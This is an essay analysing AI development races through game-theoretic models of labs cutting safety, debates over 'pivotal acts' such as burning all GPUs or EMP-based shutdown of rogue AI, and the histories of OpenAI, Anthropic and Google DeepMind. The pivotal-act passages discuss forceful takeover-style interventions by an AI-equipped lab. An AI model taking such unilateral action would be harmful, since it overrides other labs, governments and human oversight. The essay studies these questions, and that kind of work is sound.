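For example, a laggard might value winning at 100, living under a rival's AI at 20 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is then 0.8, and a leader 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.25. If the laggard comes to believe that a disaster would mean extinction and values it at −300, its enmity falls to 0.2. The leader can then take every precaution, although the laggard dislikes the leader's victory as much as before. Belief in a decisive moment makes both a rival's victory and a disaster seem permanent, so it can raise or lower enmity, depending on which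 of the two a lab comes to fear more.

Fear of disaster reduces the incentive to cut safety only if the laggard feels it and the leader knows that it does. If only the leader is afraid, it gains nothing, because its rival's enmity hasn't changed.

Both teams could also gain from an agreement to take full precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard, while the agreement would be worth 1 and 0.5. But once the leader takes full precautions, the laggard can cheat by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which would win it the race and raise its payoff to almost 0.8. So the agreement needs inspections or some way to punish cheating. Agreement is hardest to reach at an enmity of 1, where the race is most dangerous, because the laggard considers the leader's safe victory worthless and so gains nothing from it.

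In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether firms might restrain themselves without an agreement. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

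The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual pacing is stable and constant racing is not. In between, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. In one example where both outcomes are possible, a leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's earnings by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make racing the better choice. Both firms would be better off pacing if the rival were willing to slow down too.

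Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else would find restraint easier. Faster safety research also favours pacing, although in their main example even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge of teams' progress is usually dangerous, because their model gives teams different choices. Each team picks its safety level once and can't respond to the other's choice, so two teams that learn they are close can't deter each other from cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and expecting that response discourages cheating. Labs make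 decisions over years and react to each other, so this second model is the better guide, at least until a takeoff becomes too fast for anyone to react.

The risk of disaster may have to be very high before competitors have an incentive to act safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simple race game in which a disaster takes away the winnings of a player who cuts corners. When players must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, being unsafe is the only stable choice if the risk of disaster is below about 51 percent. Being safe is the only stable choice above about 92 percent, and either choice is stable between those figures. The thresholds depend on the size of the prize, which is large in this game.

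States might accept restraint at much lower levels of danger if winning were worth less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses W for the winner's advantage over a loser who survives, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. Winning is worth 1 and disaster 0. Suppose two equally matched countries have both paused. Each has an even chance of coming first, so the pause is worth 1 − W/2 to each. If one country could guarantee victory, barring disaster, by racing alone, racing would be worth 0.85 to it, so it should keep to the pause as long as W is below 0.3. A decisive advantage would put W close to 1, so belief in a decisive moment makes such a pause much harder to sustain.

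*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even an enormous danger would not slow the race. It assumes that the first to build AGI takes everything and that a disaster hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it. The harm from a disaster then doesn't affect a competitor's decision about whether to wait, because waiting only lets the rival cause the same disaster.

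The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about whether one side's restraint changes the other's behaviour. If a rival will launch on the same day with the same precautions whatever a lab does, the lab's fear of disaster gives it no reason to wait, but if the rival would slow down too, waiting reduces the danger for both. A believer in a decisive moment tends to assume that the rival won't slow down. However, a rival who shares that belief and also fears losing control has good reason to accept an offer to slow down.

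### Announcing a plan to stop everyone else

A lab's stated plans for its lead also affect how much its rivals fear losing. A pivotal act, a single use of powerful AI to end the danger from everyone else's AI, would probably require interfering with other labs. Yudkowsky's deliberately blunt example was to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

In two posts from 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending a pivotal act is harmful. In the second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he explained that other labs would worry that a lab with this plan might destroy the world by mistake, and would become more desperate to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. The lab would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might then worry that one of these employees would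 leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

Armstrong's formula shows how a lab could reduce its own safety by announcing a plan to save the world. Suppose the lab is 0.2 ahead and its rival's enmity is 0.4, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If the announcement raises the rival's enmity to 0.8, the lab can maintain only 0.25.

Critch wanted many states and companies to bring about the change together, gradually. His example was an "AI immune system" that would make the internet far more secure and use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers, operate the pulse emitters and deal with countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how forceful any solution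 would have to be.

Another defender replied that avoiding discussion of pivotal acts would leave humanity unprepared if one became necessary. A lab might then improvise one at the last minute, whereas decades of open debate could have produced a better plan. This defender preferred gentler acts, such as having fast software copies of the best thinkers, like those in Yudkowsky's example, watch over AI projects and intervene precisely. Refusing to act could also do more harm than it prevented. American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

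A third argument was that the lab's original intention hardly matters. A lab with an aligned AGI could ask it for advice, and the AGI would talk the lab out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals could foresee this, so the lab's plans shouldn't alarm them. But this works only if rivals trust that the AGI will be aligned, and Critch argued that they would fear a mistake. Even rivals who did trust it might not want their chips destroyed on its advice.

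These replies make a fair case for discussing pivotal acts openly, but they don't show that a lab can plan one without frightening its competitors, which was Critch's main concern.

### Talking a race into existence

Calling AI development a race can also raise the stakes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They worried that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, and they looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation. The race story already had some basis at the time, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had a plan for global leadership in AI.

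Labs and governments act on what they believe about their rivals, so those beliefs can start a race. In Armstrong's model, a lab with a lead of 0.4 over a rival whose enmity is 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.8. If it comes to believe its lead is only 0.1, it will cut its safety level to 0.2, even though nothing about the rival has changed. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both stable, racing is the sensible response for a side that believes, even falsely, that the other is racing.

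Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The US buildup continued anyway, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

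Fear of Nazi Germany had a similar effect on the development of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, it became popular in American policy circles to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. Combined with existing fears of China, this belief led to a strategy of stopping China from building AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that supporters of such a strategy treat the other side's decision as fixed, although racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. A writer for Lawfare adds that the race framing discourages governments from weighing costs and benefits as they do for other technologies, because it makes every policy choice a matter of speed.

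It is still reasonable to report a real race. A government that avoids the word "race" may fail to notice a reckless competitor, and a lab that pretends it has no rivals can't negotiate with them. But a false alarm is harmful in a way that most wrong forecasts are not, because the other side can see the response and may start racing too, which makes the original warning look correct.

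## Did the belief cause the racing?

Theoretical models can show how belief in a decisive moment might worsen a race. Whether it worsened the race between AI labs is a historical question, and people who know the labs well give three different answers.

Some think the belief started the race, or at least made it worse. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic exist because their founders didn't want to leave AGI to somebody else, and each new lab gave the existing ones a reason to hurry. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter complained that these two "ostensibly safety-minded" organisations were speeding up AI through "local races" with each other.

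Amodei thinks the belief has made AI development more careful. Many people could build powerful AI, so he considered how to build it as well as whether to. In September he wrote that not building it would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. In his view, a company that worries about the danger will hold back where a less worried one would go ahead, and its rivals will start to copy it.

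Others think the belief made little difference, because money and technical progress would have produced a race anyway. Amodei supports this view in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, where he says that AI consists of simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". The lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 likewise blamed "intense competitive pressure" for companies' and countries' reluctance to slow down alone.

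Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the labs with. Amodei compares Anthropic with a less worried company in the same position, while his critics compare today's world with one without Anthropic. Both could be right, since a lab can be more careful than its competitors and still speed up the whole field.

### From one plan to three labs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, blames the race on a chain of distrust among people with similar aims. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* describes a June 2025 clip in which he says Hassabis planned to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to get safety right. In his account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared this would make Hassabis a dictator, so they founded OpenAI to build AGI properly and distribute it to everybody. Then some of OpenAI's people left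 to form Anthropic.

The founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 support the step from DeepMind to OpenAI, but the evidence for the step from OpenAI to Anthropic is thinner. Someone who spoke with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. When Perrigo asked Amodei why he had left OpenAI, he attributed it to trust and shared values among his co-founders, and declined to say whether he had distrusted anyone else.

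Kokotajlo's chain requires distrust as well as the belief, because only the two together give people a reason to start a lab in order to stop another one from winning. A researcher who thinks AGI will settle everything has a good reason to join the leading lab if they trust it. Someone who dislikes that lab but expects AI to be an ordinary industry can work for a competitor without feeling that the future depends on it.

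The chain explains quite well why there were three labs where Hassabis had hoped for one, but it explains less about the companies that joined later. Zuckerberg had not ranked AI above virtual reality when Facebook bid for DeepMind, yet by 2025 he was making some of the largest pay offers in the industry. Google also outbid DeepMind for Hinton and his students in 2012, so companies were competing for AI researchers before OpenAI's founders began to worry.

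Mallaby's biography of Hassabis covers the same quarrels, but Mallaby leans towards concluding that a race was inevitable. In his account, the egos that AI attracted ended the hope for a single project. Once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Mallaby, or possibly Hassabis, also argues in the book that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to calm the rivalry among American companies.

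A reviewer of Mallaby's book was not convinced. The reviewer argued that nuclear treaties show countries can cooperate even when they are more hostile to each other than America and China are today, and that much of Mallaby's own evidence shows Musk and Altman setting off a race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer suspected that people cite China to justify a competition they want for less noble reasons.

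The point about Musk and Altman is good, because Altman named Google in his founding email and China came up only two years later. The nuclear comparison is weaker. Five countries had already built atomic weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty shows that governments can limit a race, but not that they can prevent one.

Anyone who claims the race was inevitable should also say when it had to begin. Google invented the transformer in 2017 and had more money than any start-up, but it did not hurry until ChatGPT appeared. Some race may have been inevitable eventually without having to begin in 2022. If the belief only brought the race forward by a few years, that still matters, because researchers lost those years of work on safety.

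### Anthropic withholds Claude

The labs' decisions are better evidence than general accounts, especially decisions made when a lab could easily have waited. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a new chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided not to release it, and the company kept testing it internally.

Amodei has given the same reason several times since. On a podcast in February 2026, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He was less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but said it was not totally clear-cut.

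All the commercial pressure was towards releasing Claude. Anthropic was a small start-up that would need enormous sums for computing, and no competitor had a similar product on the market. A company with no belief in a decisive moment would probably have launched Claude within a few months to attract customers and impress investors. The decision to hold Claude back is therefore the best single piece of evidence that the belief can restrain a lab.

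However, waiting was probably a smaller sacrifice than it looks now. Nobody in 2022 knew that a chatbot was about to become the fastest-growing consumer application in history. OpenAI was not rushing to release its similar projects either. AI companies in general seem to have been fairly cautious about launching new models, presumably to protect their reputations as well as the public, so an ordinary start-up might have waited a little too.

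All these explanations also date from after ChatGPT, when a decision to wait had become something to be proud of. In the earliest, *Core views* from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. That fits a fear of starting a race, because a model can't alarm competitors much if they have already released something close to it.

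Anthropic's restraint also depended on what its rivals did. By Amodei's account, the company waited until someone else had started the arms race and then felt free to release its model. He thinks the world "gained a few months".

### OpenAI releases ChatGPT

Anthropic's decision did not keep Claude secret, and in mid-November 2022 OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman then told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, according to a June 2026 Reuters article that Daily Sabah carried as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat-based assistant, alongside GPT-4. One person remembered the change of plan as "We got to ship this in two weeks." ChatGPT came out on November 30.

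Anthropic did have a chatbot, but Mallaby writes that the rumour of its launch was false because the company was not about to release anything. As in Armstrong's model, a false report that a lab has lost its lead can make it hurry, just as a true one would.

OpenAI would almost certainly have done the same thing if nobody there had ever heard of a decisive moment. Companies often bring a launch forward when they hear that a competitor has a similar product, and the risk of being second to market would have been reason enough. A lab that expected the first AGI to rule the world might even have held its chatbot back, because every rich company learns from a popular chatbot what to build next, as Google did from ChatGPT.

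The belief might have led OpenAI to spend the months until March on further tests, but the Reuters account gives no sign that it did. OpenAI sincerely held that early release was good for safety, which can justify releasing a chatbot in November but doesn't explain why November was suddenly better than March.

The belief still mattered indirectly, because without it there might have been no Anthropic for OpenAI to hear rumours about. If Anthropic had launched Claude at the end of August 2022, the public race would have begun three months earlier than it did. If Anthropic had never existed and OpenAI had launched in mid-March 2023, the race would have begun about three and a half months later than it did. By this rough comparison, Anthropic's existence brought the race forward by slightly more than its restraint delayed it.

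This is approximate, because OpenAI had only considered March and another company might have been first. But when Amodei says the world gained a few months, he makes only the comparison that favours his company.

### Google goes to war

Hassabis at first warned publicly against moving fast, in a rare interview given around the time ChatGPT went viral and described in TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*. But five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby that "this is wartime", because OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

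By then Google was merging DeepMind with Google Brain. The belief in a decisive moment seems unlikely to have caused the merger. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which gave the company good reason to combine two research groups doing overlapping work. In Mallaby's account of disagreements around 2017, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, comes across as rather short-sighted about AI's potential. If that is accurate, Pichai did not need to believe in a decisive moment to join the race once he had a business to defend.

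The merger changed how Hassabis's researchers worked. He and his colleagues had looked down on OpenAI's methods as brute force without intelligence. Now he borrowed the idea of "strike teams" from his years in video games and moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Google was hurrying out of fear of OpenAI, and within two and a half years its Gemini model overtook OpenAI's on benchmarks. OpenAI responded with a "code red" at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

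Unlike Pichai, Hassabis held the belief, so he is a better test of whether it restrains people. He could have argued that DeepMind existed to prevent such a contest and refused to lead Google's side of it, but he took the job. He may have reasoned that somebody else would otherwise run Google's AI with less care, which is a version of Altman's argument from 2015, or he may have enjoyed the competition. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby thought this was normal for a successful founder. Either way, the belief did not slow Hassabis down, and it may have helped him see the job as a duty.

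### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had far more to lose when it most recently decided to wait. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his announcement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic now required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

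Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. Amodei said the delay would continue beyond January if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the delay happens only once and Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and existing models during it. By the same forecasting model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities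 research would have a larger effect. If the company kept it up throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

The commercial pressure is harder to read than in 2022. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by listing on the stock market. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though new shareholders might be expected to dislike a delay. One day's price also reflects other news, but investors evidently did not think they had lost much.

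In September, David Karpf, a critic of the industry, observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not concerned enough to postpone Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic sold the shares on November 19 and announced its delay 11 days later. Postponing the sale would have been a more expensive sign of concern, but it would also have left Anthropic with less money for the safety work it wanted to do.

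A lab without the belief would probably have started training on schedule, but it might also have delayed. The first improvement Amodei mentioned was to the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Any company would want to protect an asset that valuable before spending a fortune on a new one. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a sacrifice, which made this more than a delay. If Anthropic has really moved them, that is better evidence of restraint than the delay itself, because it can't easily get their months of work back.

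That second commenter also explained why a worried lab might refuse to stop. In the commenter's example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does, so stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely. But the argument is incomplete, because Anthropic might not come first and its presence might make the race more dangerous. If it has one chance in three of winning, staying in adds about seven percentage points to the chance that things go well, so it should stop if its participation makes the whole race more than about seven points riskier. Anthropic itself has argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world needs.

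Anthropic held back in 2022, when no rival had launched a chatbot, and again in 2026, after the biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace. But it released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already out. This pattern suggests that the belief restrains a lab mainly when it can wait without falling behind its rivals.

### Wealth, curiosity and rivalry

Perhaps the founders simply wanted to be rich. At Musk's trial, Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his top priority. But Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that he had considered in his journal how he could make a billion dollars, and that he has since made about $30 billion.

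People have less reason to pose in a journal than in court or in an email to a donor, so the notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted a great deal of money. They fit what he and Sutskever admitted in 2017, that the prospect of financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. The notes are weaker evidence that money caused the racing. Brockman had left a successful payments company to help found a nonprofit, which would be an odd first step if he only wanted a billion dollars. The two motives also support each other, because anyone who expects AGI to be the most valuable technology ever made will expect its owners to become very rich.

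Greed alone doesn't explain some of the founders' major choices. DeepMind's founders turned down a higher bid from Facebook, and Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence to Meta. Musk wanted control more than money. He had argued that AGI belonged in a nonprofit, but in 2025 he assembled a group of profit-seeking investors that offered $97 billion for OpenAI's assets.

Scientific curiosity is an older motive than money or fear. Mallaby's book repeats an exchange in which Hinton predicted that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could offer the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Curiosity can explain why people build something they fear, even if they have no theory about who should build it first, but not why they would rush out a product in two weeks.

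Personal rivalry can also explain racing. The head of a company that evaluates AI models told Reuters that "it's all-out war" between OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei. At a summit in India in February 2026, the prime minister invited the executives on stage to join hands, and the two men, standing next to each other, refused. Their companies also raced to go public. OpenAI had been aiming for September. Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later. When OpenAI's finance chief doubted that the company could be ready in time, Altman reportedly told her to work it out or find bankers and lawyers who could.

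The theory of a decisive moment has almost nothing to do with this contest over share listings. The first company to list may raise more money for computing, and analysts told Reuters that it could also influence how investors judge the other's accounts, but these are ordinary commercial advantages. If the two companies race this hard over a share sale, they probably don't need a theory about AGI to race over models.

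The rivalry came partly from the belief, however. Many OpenAI employees took Anthropic's founding as a rebuke to Altman, and they were furious to learn in 2023 that OpenAI's board had discussed putting Amodei in charge. A dispute about who could be trusted with AGI had become a feud between two groups of people that no longer depends on anyone's view of takeoff.

### The cost of staying in

The need for computing power might explain the racing, regardless of anyone's character. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models begun that year to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the generation after that. To stay at the frontier at that cost, a company has to find customers or investors, and both want better models soon. A lab that needs $10 billion will come under this pressure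 however careful it is and whatever its founders believe.

Google DeepMind offers a rough test of whether labs raced mainly because they needed money. If so, DeepMind should have raced least, because its parent company can pay its bills. That wealth does seem to have affected its products. Hassabis told Axios in January 2026 that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about things like advertising, while OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, was testing ads. But DeepMind still moved to an emergency pace in 2023. The need to pay for computing is therefore a better explanation for why labs sell products than for why they race.

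The cost also depends on labs' choices, since nobody has to train the largest possible model every year. Labs do so because they expect bigger models to be more valuable and expect rivals to build them. The belief raises both expectations, but so would ordinary optimism about profits. Amodei also responded to a rival's success as a maker of phones or cars would have. Around late 2024, according to Daily Sabah, he saw OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, and moved researchers to the same approach.

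### Ideology and advertising

Some critics doubt that the belief is a sincere forecast with accidental side effects. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and argue that these movements' values descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, can go through standard safety tests, but nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to go back to building systems for defined tasks.

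Gebru and Torres reject both the singleton and the race to the top, but their view of the cause is close to Kokotajlo's. They too think that ideas set the field on this course, and they conclude that the field could choose a different one. Their engineering argument doesn't depend on the history, and it gets some support from the labs' difficulty in deciding whether a new model has crossed a threshold. Their account of the belief's origins doesn't show whether the belief is true. It is also weaker evidence about racing, because companies that have never shown much interest in these movements have spent just as eagerly on AI.

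Hao's *Empire of AI* puts more weight on power. According to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, its thesis is that AI companies seize data, labour, energy and political influence from around the world while presenting the result as inevitable progress. If she is right, inevitability is partly a story that benefits the people who tell it. That is a problem for the argument that the belief made no difference because the race would have happened anyway. Altman began his 2015 email to Musk by claiming that nobody could stop AI, and used that claim to justify a new lab. When enough powerful people reason like that, their reasoning helps cause the race and makes it very hard to stop.

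A simpler charge is that talk of catastrophe sells products. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She says the company has always focused too much on future disasters and too little on the errors and misuse of today's chatbots. Anthropic is open about hoping to profit from its reputation. Jack Clark, its policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money".

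Marketing can explain public essays, and perhaps a training delay that the company announced, but it is a poor explanation of what people wrote in private. OpenAI's founders worried about an AGI dictatorship in emails that they did not expect customers to read, and in 2017 two of them risked their largest donation over this concern. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 would also have been strange advertising, since it kept the product away from customers. The decision could have been sincere and still become marketing later, when many people in AI safety came to see it as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money.

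### What evidence would settle it

Records from the time would help most. The Musk trial made public much of what OpenAI's founders thought between 2015 and 2018, but no public record of 2022 is as detailed. Messages from OpenAI in the two weeks before ChatGPT's launch might show what Altman feared. If he wrote about users and press coverage, the motive was commercial. If he wrote mostly about Amodei, it was personal. If he wrote about who would control AGI, the belief influenced even a product launch. Notes from Anthropic in the summer of 2022 would show whether anyone there mentioned an arms race before it became an appealing explanation.

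Comparing companies would also help. Before ChatGPT, Google had the technology and the money but less of the belief, and it moved slowly, while OpenAI pushed ahead with much less money. That suggests the belief affected when the race began. After ChatGPT, companies with very different ideas about AGI all sped up, which suggests that they no longer needed the belief to race. The comparison is imperfect because Google also had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect, and a start-up has neither. It would be better to compare two companies of similar size and wealth whose leaders disagree about whether a decisive moment is coming.

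A change of leader can provide similar evidence inside a single company. If Hassabis's personal ambition or sense of destiny was driving Google DeepMind, its pace should have changed after he gave up daily control in August 2026. It is too early to tell, and he is still its chairman. If the pace stays the same for a year or two under Kavukcuoglu, explanations that depend on Hassabis's character will look weaker.

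The most convincing evidence that the belief restrains labs would be a lab making a large sacrifice that brought it no publicity while its rivals pressed ahead. Anthropic may face such a choice in January 2027. If its security or alignment work falls short of the standard it has set, and OpenAI and Google are already training their next models, a further delay would set it back much more than the first one did. A start on schedule would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have met its standard or might have lowered it. The independent evaluators now working inside the company could report which it did, if it lets them publish what they see.
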